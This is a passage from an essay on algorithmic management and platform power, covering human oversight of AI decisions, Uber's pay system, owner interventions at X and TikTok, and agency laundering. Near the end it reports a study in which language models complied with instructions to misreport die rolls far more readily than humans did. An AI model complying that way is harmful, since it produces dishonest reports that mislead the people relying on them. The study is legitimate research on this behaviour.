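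Participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the right one themselves. This might matter in a closure system where confirming a closure takes one click and reinstating somebody takes a written explanation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, perhaps because it was small, or because people were already doing their best at a task they found hard. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who admired it.

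Dissanayake and colleagues gave reviewers more time and more ways to investigate. Their 36 participants each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a fault in two. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed 43 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

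Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 silent faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 if a correct task came in between. The 1-of-11 result comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades that fast. Tasks in which participants fixed the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

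Oversight can fail for reasons other than too much trust. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

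Participants followed both kinds of AI equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Participants had favoured women without AI, but they discriminated against women when they used the generic AI, which was biased. They often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but this did not remove its bias.

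Other results suggest much stronger deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people using a racially biased hiring AI picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while most of the nine used people with no stake in the task or no relevant knowledge.

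Experts with time and a reason to care may be decent overseers, but the people who review closed accounts are rarely in that position. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said of Gmail account bans that reviewers have many cases and little time. The call-centre staff who closed some of Foodinho's accounts may not even have had instructions.

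### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements cover noticing, correcting and stopping, along with some prediction, but the company still sets the goal. A separate article requires companies that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

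On paper this is better than most of the policies Green criticised, since it names the bias and calls for more than a person's presence. But it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness may not help much, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the silent faults after a plain warning about the checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists other requirements, including detectable errors, effective interventions, and enough time and resources. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not damage a reviewer's career, as it easily could in an office that measures cases closed per hour.

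The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes AI that recruits workers, evaluates them or helps decide whether to end their contracts, so it would probably cover machine-learning software that closes couriers' accounts. The Act might never apply to the rule that triggered the e-mail to Galassi's account, because it defines AI systems by their ability to infer, which a fixed rule does not have.

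Other EU law covers part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated, and courts have treated decisions as solely automated despite token human approval. The 2024 directive on platform work goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states were given until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules.

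### Ten thousand closed accounts

A hypothetical delivery firm closes 10,000 accounts a month on its software's recommendation, about twice the rate at which Foodinho blocked and deactivated accounts in 2022. Every closure needs human approval, and three reviewers divide the work. If each spends 150 hours a month on it, they have 450 hours in total, or an average of 162 seconds per account.

Suppose that 500 of the closures are wrong. In 200 of them the software has misread something simple, like an expiry date, and the other 300 depend on how the fraud rules apply to unusual circumstances. If the reviewers do as well as Beck and colleagues' participants, they catch 164 of the simple errors (82%) and 93 of the others (31%), or 257 in total. Reviewers approve the remaining 243 closures, and those couriers wrongly lose their accounts.

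The firm could review closures more carefully. If a careful review took 10.8 minutes, the time that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent on tasks where they fixed the fault, 10,000 reviews would take 1,800 hours and require twelve reviewers. A company of this size could afford the nine extra salaries. It could also have someone investigate 200 random closures each month for half an hour each. That would take 100 hours and measure the error rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the software is closing accounts too readily.

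So the firm's position is fairly strong, even though its reviewers miss nearly half of the errors. The courier's is much weaker:

| Ability | Firm | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Strong: it decides how much fraud and how many wrongful closures to accept | None |
| Predicting behaviour | Good for monthly totals, poor for single cases | Good for simple rules that the firm publishes, poor for suspected fraud |
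| Noticing departures | Weak with the three reviewers alone, good with sampling | Immediate for their own account, though often without the real reason |
| Correcting in time | Strong for the system as a whole, patchy for single cases | Weak: they can appeal, but somebody else decides |
| Giving the system up | Affordable, if it hires more reviewers | Possible, at the cost of the income |

The firm may not notice its mistakes, because wrongly excluded couriers stop appearing in the data and executives see that a human approved every closure. If the executives conclude that all is well, they have lost part of their control without realising it, although they could recover it with 100 hours of work a month. Executives who know about the 243 and prefer to save the salaries have lost no control.

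*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the person operating the system, and should also consider whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. By that standard, this courier has very little control. Extra reviewers would make a wrongful closure less likely, but they wouldn't give the courier any more control. The courier's only formal power is to appeal, and if the same three reviewers also handle appeals from 1,000 couriers a month, the time available for each case falls from 162 seconds to 147.

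## The case that platform algorithms serve their owners

The hypothetical firm that closed 10,000 accounts a month kept most of the control over its software, and its couriers had almost none. According to three popular theories, this is normal on platforms. In all three, the software serves its owners, but the theories differ on what the owners take and from whom.

### Surveillance, decay and rent

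Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, popularised the term *surveillance capitalism* in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that platforms record what people do and use part of the data to improve their services. They feed the rest, which she calls "behavioral surplus", into models that predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. In her view, companies gradually move from watching people to steering them because predictions are most reliable when the company causes the behaviour it predicts. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players to real places to catch virtual creatures. Restaurants and shops paid the game's maker for the visitors it sent them.

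The writer Cory Doctorow calls the way platforms decay *enshittification*. In a January 2023 essay, he described three stages. A platform first gives users a good deal, at a loss if necessary, until they cannot easily leave. It then makes their deal worse to attract business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once the business customers depend on the platform too, the owner takes back the value from both groups, leaving just enough to keep them. Software makes this easy because it lets the owner change prices, pay and rankings for each person from one minute to the next, a practice Doctorow calls "twiddling".

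The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that platforms have replaced profit with rent. A capitalist makes a profit by selling something for more than it cost to produce, and competitors can reduce that profit. Rent is a payment for access to something the payer cannot get elsewhere, such as a landlord's field. He says Amazon is not really a market, because one company's algorithm decides which buyers meet which sellers, and the sellers, whom he compares to vassals, pay for access. He calls users who write reviews and posts "cloud serfs", because their unpaid work makes the owner's property more valuable.

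Uber is a poor example of surveillance capitalism, because it mainly uses its predictions to set fares and drivers' pay, not to sell them. It fits Doctorow's stages well, because drivers joined on good terms that later got worse. Varoufakis could cite it too, since drivers supply the car and the labour and still give up part of every fare for access to passengers. In *Uber's labor crash*, Doctorow (2026) also uses feudal vocabulary when he doubts that Uber can afford to replace its "serfs" with robots.

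The remedies differ as well. Zuboff wants to outlaw the trade in behavioural predictions. Doctorow wants people to be able to leave a platform without losing their contacts, and Varoufakis wants to put the platforms under common ownership.

### The argument they share

Despite these differences, all three theories support roughly the same argument about power:

1. Owners choose what the software aims at.
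2. The gains go to the owners.
3. Owners can change the software when they want to.
4. So the power over workers and users belongs to the owners.

Profit is evidence about whose aims the software serves, though it is not part of effective control, since people can hold power at a loss. The argument leaves out whether owners notice what the software does. Owners who have not noticed a problem will not want to change anything, so the third premise could be true of owners who understand very little about the software.

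There is good evidence that owners choose what their platforms' algorithms aim for. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, report that, according to documents published with Twitter's code in 2023, the weight of a reply was 27 times that of a like, or 150 times if the original poster went on to engage with the reply. Somebody at the company picked those weights, which favor posts that start conversations or arguments. At Uber, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told investors in February 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

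### Uber's share of the fare

The premise about gains is the easiest to test with numbers. Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share changes from trip to trip.

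*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the change. The Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for drivers. Through the group, 258 drivers used their legal right to request their own data from Uber. The data covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber's median share rose from 25% to 29%, but its mean share stayed at 25%, as the company had said. An invented set of five trips shows how both can be true, and why neither figure measures Uber's share of total fares. Suppose passengers pay £6, £10, £10, £14 and £60, and Uber's shares of those fares are −10%, 29%, 29%, 32% and 45%. The negative share means Uber paid the driver more than the passenger paid. The mean share is 25% and the median is 29%, yet Uber keeps £36.68 of the £100, or about 37%, because it takes its biggest share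 from the most expensive trip.

Binns and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The more the passenger paid, the larger Uber's share was and the less the driver earned per minute. They also found that the amount Uber kept, after paying the driver, for each hour of a driver's work on a job rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This amount is not profit, because Uber has other costs. The earlier period also includes the pandemic.

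Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before their own costs, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures cover all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time spent driving to passengers and carrying them, and on that basis pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from longer unpaid waiting rather than lower pay per job. Extra waiting drivers cost Uber very little and get passengers a car sooner. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

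The study has limits. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and those who give their data to a campaign group may be unhappier than most. The study also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the arrival of new drivers, which would also have lengthened the waits.

Later figures support the same conclusion but vary widely. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes a June 2026 study in which Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined about 50,000 trips by three American drivers. Uber kept 15% to 20% of their fares in the early years, and by 2026 its average share had passed 50% in many US cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that the gap between fares and pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and grew sharply after the company switched to upfront pricing in 2022.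 Three drivers cannot represent a country, but long records like theirs are useful evidence of when changes happened.

Uber calculates a lower share than its critics do, partly because it deducts insurance costs first. Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips one driver made on the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating costs Uber reported for them ranged from $13.75 to $50. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay explained the variation, but the day, the time and the type of service did not. If that holds more widely, the deduction is a poor measure of what a given trip costs Uber.

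*Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report based on tax data for 1.4 million trips, found that Uber's average take per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it kept 35% of each fare. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The consultancy Oxera, commissioned by the group, estimates that affected drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year in the UK since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022 (Richardson 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). Uber rejects the allegations and says most of the fare still goes to drivers (Irish Examiner, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

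Most of this evidence comes from drivers or their representatives, so the exact amounts may be unreliable. But it covers several cities and kinds of record, and even Uber claims only that its percentage has stayed "relatively flat", which could still mean it keeps much more money per hour. Some of that money has probably reached shareholders. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, notes that Uber's free cash flow grew by nearly $10 billion, and its share price as much as fivefold, over the period in which one of Sherman's drivers saw Uber's cut rise from 15% to more than 50%. Uber's business also grew enormously in those years, so drivers' lost pay can explain only part of these gains.

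### When owners step in

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. The following February, his post about the Super Bowl got about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to California that night to demand answers, and his deputies told engineers to fix the problem or lose their jobs. About 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon, the software was boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 and exempting them from the rules that keep a single account from flooding the feed.

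Musk called the story "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Fortune, 2023). He also mentioned a temporary bug in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*. But Platformer had interviews and internal documents, and data that researchers at Queensland University of Technology collected from Twitter appear to support its account, according to Nickels (2023) in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*.

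If Platformer is right, Musk changed what millions of people saw within about a day, without finding out what had been wrong. Engineers suspected that many users had blocked or muted him, but by some internal estimates his posts also appeared only half as often as the system should normally have shown them. The multiplier boosted them whatever the cause. It also overshot, filling people's feeds with his posts until they complained and the company reduced it. The episode is strong evidence that owners can override a ranking system, but it isn't evidence that they understand it.

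In January 2023 the journalist Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that TikTok employees had a tool to "heat" a video, which meant pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos made up about 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to diversify the feed and introduce new creators, and that these amounted to roughly 0.002% of the videos in American feeds. Both figures could be accurate, because TikTok's is a share of videos and the document's is a share of views.

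Doctorow used heating as one of his main illustrations of enshittification. He compared TikTok to a fairground operator who lets one visitor win a giant teddy bear in the morning so that everyone who sees it will try their luck. TikTok could likewise give a few performers or brands a large audience to persuade others to invest in the platform. But Forbes also reported that some employees had used heating in ways the owners had not intended, breaking company rules to promote videos by friends, partners or themselves.

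Audits can show how a feed affects its users, but they rarely show who wanted those effects. The strongest recent audit is a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The feed also showed conservative posts more readily than liberal ones, according to PsyPost.

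That 4.7-point difference is close to what Robert Dahl meant by power, but we can't tell from it whose power it is. Musk might have ordered a tilt to the right, or a system that rewards replies might have favoured political activists without anyone asking for it. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found a similar imbalance on a platform with different owners, and the cause is just as uncertain there.

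Published code has not settled the matter. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, by tracing each decision back from the finished feed. They found 13 places where the working system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder when X began using Grok, its own language model, for some of this work. One visible line reduces the score of posts from accounts a user does not follow, multiplying it by 0.75, but X can change that factor on its servers without changing the public code. Audits have limits too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits, often with different results, and showed that findings go out of date quickly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a deliberate adjustment from a side effect, though the owners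 may be able to.

### Jill Lepore's artificial state

In *The Artificial State* (2024), the historian Jill Lepore extends the case from single platforms to government. She begins with a machine at a 1962 Republican convention that printed Senator Jacob Javits's opinions on slips of paper, and argues that computers have since taken over much of the work of American politics, including running campaigns and communicating with voters. Her term "the artificial state" refers to the digital infrastructure that strategists and companies use to automate political discourse, a definition quoted in Engineering Ethics Blog's *How Artificial Is the Artificial State?* (2024).

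Jill Lepore's 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, goes further. In NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she called the artificial state the successor to liberal democracy. In an artificial state, she said, private corporations own public debate and take over much of what governments do. She summed it up as "government by machine instead of government by consent".

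Lepore's argument is mostly about owners, although that phrase sounds like the loss-of-control reading. She warned in the same interview of being ruled by "the three richest men on the planet". According to Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), she also said that corporate interests ultimately control the machines. Unlike the other three writers, she thinks most of this came about by accident. Pollsters replaced doorstep interviews with telephone calls because calls were more efficient, and many later steps seemed just as harmless. In her view, executives recognised some of the damage only afterwards, and they carried on despite it.

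If Lepore is right, owners did not have to plan their power. They only had to find themselves with it and keep it, as bosses do on Muldoon and Raekstad's account. Her evidence is less helpful on whether owners could give up or redirect that power, because the decline of democracy she describes would look much the same either way. According to Arun's *Restricting Platform Creep*, the largest platforms also influence the press, universities and the people who write the rules for them, which is one reason to think that owners can defend their power.

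### Objections and replies

The critic Evgeny Morozov, reviewing Zuboff's book in The Baffler in 2019, argued that its central idea is circular because it explains companies' data collection by surveillance capitalism and defines surveillance capitalism by what those companies do. He argued that ordinary capitalism, in which firms look for profit wherever they can find it, would explain the same facts. He later made a similar complaint about theories of technofeudalism, noting that the big technology companies invest heavily in research and equipment and do not just collect rent.

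Supporters of the owner-power reading can accept most of this. Ordinary capitalists also own the machinery and keep the profits, so owners would still hold the power if the system were just called capitalism. But ordinary capitalists also face competitors, and if competition leaves them only one workable objective, it is unclear whether they choose it. Zuboff and Varoufakis both describe companies with a lot of freedom to act. Supporters who give up that part of their theories need separate evidence that companies have this freedom.

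Another objection is that predicting behaviour works less well than the companies selling it claim. Doctorow himself argued this against Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), attributing the platforms' power to monopoly rather than skill at persuasion. An experiment at eBay gives this objection some support. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis had the company stop paying for advertisements on searches that included the name "eBay", and nearly all the visitors came anyway through the unpaid search results. The search engines had been making money from advertisements that hardly influenced anyone, which counts against Zuboff's argument but not against the claim that the gains go to owners.

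Political influence also looks modest so far. Gauthier and colleagues described the effects they measured as small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and found no change in which party people identified with. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, but they may have missed some. According to the University of St.Gallen, switching off the algorithm on X did not undo its influence, because people kept following the accounts it had shown them.

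It is disputed whether Uber's software targets individuals at all. In a 2026 test by Consumer Reports, 174 volunteers checked prices for more than 40 routes on Uber and Lyft, with everyone on a route checking at nearly the same moment. On the 30 routes that volunteers checked remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 50%. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber attributes the differences to market conditions that change in real time, and denies that it personalises fares. The company also denies using a driver's record of accepting or refusing trips to set that driver's pay. Even if Uber is right on all these points, it still decides how to divide the fare, and a driver who needs the work may have to accept a poor offer whether or not the software predicted that they would. Weak prediction is therefore a much bigger problem for Zuboff's theory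 than for Doctorow's or Varoufakis's.

The most important objection for the loss-of-control reading is that people can profit from something they don't control, as farmers profit from rain. Owners might likewise get rich from software they cannot steer, as long as its behavior happens to change in profitable ways.

This comparison seems wrong for Uber's pay system. Uber decided to separate drivers' pay from passengers' fares, removed the fares from drivers' weekly reports, and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Farmers have no such control over the weather. Uber may well be unable to say why it offered one driver £7 and another £8 for similar trips, but it can raise or lower its overall share without knowing that.

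The objection is harder to dismiss for X's shift to the right. The shift may suit Musk, but that alone does not show that he caused it. The way to tell control from luck is to look for cases where the system does something the owner dislikes. Documents showing that Facebook's executives rejected fixes proposed by their own staff are also useful, because the executives must have known about the fixes and been able to adopt them. The Super Bowl post is a more direct test, since the ranking system was working against Musk and he got it changed in about a day. That is better evidence of control than any profit figure, although it involved only one account and a goal that Musk could check by opening the app.

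## The algorithm as an excuse for managers

Elon Musk could have X's ranking changed within about a day, but companies tend to tell the people affected by their software that its results are outside the company's control. In 2013 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of the company's surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price," and explained that Uber had algorithms to work out what the market was. By that account, nobody at Uber decided what drivers earned on a busy night. If the account was inaccurate, Kalanick was using the software as an excuse, and sociologists of work have a theory of why an employer would want one.

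### From the foreman to the app

Labour process theory starts from the fact that an employer buys a person's capacity to work for a set time but makes money only from the work they do. A warehouse that hires a packer for eight hours might get 300 parcels packed, or 500. The employer wants more, the packer has reasons to hold back, and much of management consists of closing the gap between what workers could do and what they do.

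Harry Braverman started the modern debate with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that employers close the gap by relying less on workers' skill. Gandini's *Labour Process Theory and the Gig Economy* quotes Braverman's description of the employer's ideal, a workplace where everything is written down in rules or lists, which machines might consult, so that one worker can replace another with little disruption.

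Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), divided control into three tasks: directing workers, evaluating them, and disciplining them with rewards and punishments. A foreman does all this in person. Employers can also build control into machinery, as on an assembly line, or write it into rules, as in a large office. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research on workplace software and added algorithmic control, with two mechanisms for each of Edwards's tasks:

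| | Foreman | Assembly line | Rulebook | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Spoken orders | Pace and sequence of the line | Job descriptions, checklists, scripts | Restricting and recommending |
| Evaluation | Watching people work | Records of output and absences | Supervisors' judgments and metrics | Recording and rating |
| Discipline | Praise, threats, dismissal | Replacement by workers waiting for a job | Promotion, pay, dismissal under set rules | Replacing and rewarding |

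Older forms of control already let managers deflect complaints by blaming the speed of the line or company policy. Algorithms make this easier because they are harder to inspect. Kellogg and colleagues give three reasons: companies keep their methods secret, most workers lack the technical training to understand them, and even specialists can't fully interpret some learned models. Only the last could mean that nobody knows the reason for a decision.

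One of their examples comes from Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteers. Its software learned that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Probably no manager would have written that rule, but people at the charity decided to let the software order the queue. They had good reason to keep it, because high-risk texters now waited 39 seconds for a reply instead of 120.

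### The alibi claim

The alibi claim is that saying "the algorithm decided" hides a choice managers made and helps a company present its workers as independent. A company that orders people to work on Saturday night looks like their employer and may owe them an employer's duties, while one that only tells them demand is high then looks more like an information service.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), which draws on about 1,350 items gathered over nine months, mostly from five online forums for Uber drivers, and on long interviews with seven drivers. In a Californian lawsuit over whether drivers were employees, Uber wrote, "We make our money from licensing software", and its British contract called the driver a "customer". Yet Uber set the fares, gave drivers about 15 seconds to accept a trip without seeing the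 destination, and expected them to accept as many as 80% or 90% of requests. Some drivers could earn a guaranteed hourly rate, but typically only if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. This arrangement was close to a shift, although Uber described it as something drivers opted into.

Drivers who tried to log off might get a message saying that demand was very high in their area, which had much the same purpose as a boss asking them to stay. Some of Uber's messages only predicted demand. One driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead". Support replied that the company based its predictions on previous years and that they would never be completely accurate, although Uber had presented demand as a fact when it wanted drivers on the road.

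People who post on drivers' forums may be angrier than most drivers, and the study included only seven interviews. These limits matter less for the contract, the court papers and the acceptance rules, which didn't depend on who posted or was interviewed. The study is also a decade old, although Uber's later changes to drivers' pay were choices of the same kind.

Gandini's theory is that logging in to a platform puts workers under a manager's authority, as clocking in does at a factory. He thinks managers only seem absent, because they are still there behind the screen, where workers can't reach them. His account of Uber relies heavily on Rosenblat and Stark, so it is an interpretation of their evidence rather than a second set of findings.

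*Unveiling ‘Algorithm Governance’* provides more independent evidence by comparing two delivery companies in Belgium. Just Eat Takeaway used couriers with employment contracts, mostly paid by the hour and often hired through agencies. Its software rated them and helped to select some for promotion to "driver captain". Deliveroo paid self-employed couriers per delivery, under a 2016 law that taxed such earnings at only 10% up to about €7,170 a year. If delivery software dictated the terms of work, the two companies should have ended up with similar terms. The comparison is short and covers only two firms, but it suggests that the companies had a choice and that tax law influenced it more than the technology did.

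### Blaming the system or blaming the operator

Philosophers have a name for one version of the excuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid a row, she hands the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. In simplified form, people launder their agency when:

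1. they are morally responsible for some matter;
2. they give a person, process or machine a part in causing what happens;
3. they present it as neutral, reliable or something similar;
4. this obscures how far they caused the result themselves; and
5. they therefore fail to account properly for what happened.

Suppose the head sets up a committee because she believes in departmental democracy, and she can predict its vote just as accurately. Rubel and colleagues don't call this laundering, because she only has to explain her decision to set up the committee.

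They use the definition to separate two kinds of message that Uber sent to drivers. Reminding a driver that she is close to her earnings goal is not laundering, because Uber openly says it does this to keep people driving. A surge forecast, by contrast, draws drivers to a busy area, and if enough come, supply catches up with demand and the higher fares disappear. Uber designed the surge, advertised it and helped to end it, so blaming the market leaves out most of what the drivers would want to know.

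In *The Flexibility Trap*, Razavi Yekta (2024) describes agency laundering as a deliberate effort to shield people from blame. Rubel and colleagues think a company can also do it through negligence. Their broader definition makes the charge easier to prove but less informative about power, since a company that fails to explain its software may simply not understand it.

Blame can also shift from the system to a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blames the nearest human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

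One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but their control room didn't directly show the water level in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

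After Sebastian Galassi's death, Foodinho cited human error, which looks more like this pattern than like agency laundering. Anyone looking only for companies that blame the algorithm would miss such cases. Yet both patterns draw attention away from the people who ordered or designed the system.

### Experiments on blame and cheating

An excuse is only useful if people accept it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge gender discrimination in hiring by either a person or an algorithm. The eight experiments involved more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway, according to Gaskell in *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated, and were less likely to find the company legally liable.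 Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

Bigman and colleagues think this happens because people don't see machines as having prejudiced motives. In one experiment, participants were angrier about a biased algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it. The excuse may therefore weaken once people know who made the software.

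*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), complicates this explanation. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. The poster covers perceived motives, not outrage or liability, so Bigman's main result could still be right for some other reason. But a company can't count on the software to calm people down, especially the people it has just rejected.

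Handing a task to a machine may also change how the person in charge behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a study published in *Nature*, had participants observe ten die rolls in private and paid them one cent for every point reported. Somebody who always reported a six would make about 25 cents more, on average, than somebody honest. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

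| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same.

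With the dial, people could get false reports without ever asking for one. Those who turned it towards profit still controlled the machine, which did roughly what they could expect from its label. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to spell out every false report. Participants didn't seek out the vaguer methods either. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected them to delegate more often when they could do it vaguely.

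An executive who tells engineers to raise profit per trip is in much the same position as the person with the dial. The comparison is limited, because the participants were playing for cents and had no lawyers, colleagues or customers to worry about.

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked the models for more cheating. But when the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models, complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they would have earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced the cheating considerably.

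The software's obedience may matter more to this dispute than the dial does. A shift manager can refuse an order or quietly carry it out badly. If software replaces that manager, whoever sets the goals meets less resistance and has more power over the workers.

### Staff who cannot explain or reverse a decision

The claim that managers use the algorithm as an excuse doesn't fit well with the staff who stood between Uber and its drivers. Some of the Uber support staff in Rosenblat and Stark's study worked for outside agencies or in the Philippines, and they mostly sent template replies. Drivers called them "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their e-mails, hoping to reach someone with more authority. No local manager could settle a grievance as a foreman might have, because Uber had divided up the foreman's job. Software assigned trips, passengers rated drivers, and drivers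 whose average rating fell below about 4.6 out of 5 risked losing their accounts.

A support worker in that position who says "the system did it and I can't change it" is probably telling the truth, but someone else at the company may be able to change it. Uber once cut a Texas driver's pay for a trip roughly in half because the passenger complained about an inefficient route. The driver sent in dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber gave him the money back.

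Employees who can see that the software is wrong may not be free to ignore it. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose salespeople had to follow a model's recommendations without seeing what they were based on. The salespeople often disagreed with the model and only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them. The pressure to comply came from the employer, since the model had no way to enforce its recommendations.

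Houston's school district is a harder case, because managers had difficulties too. In 2012 the district began a drive to remove ineffective teachers, using software called EVAAS that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. In the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The software company kept its method secret. The district told teachers that it could not correct an individual score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

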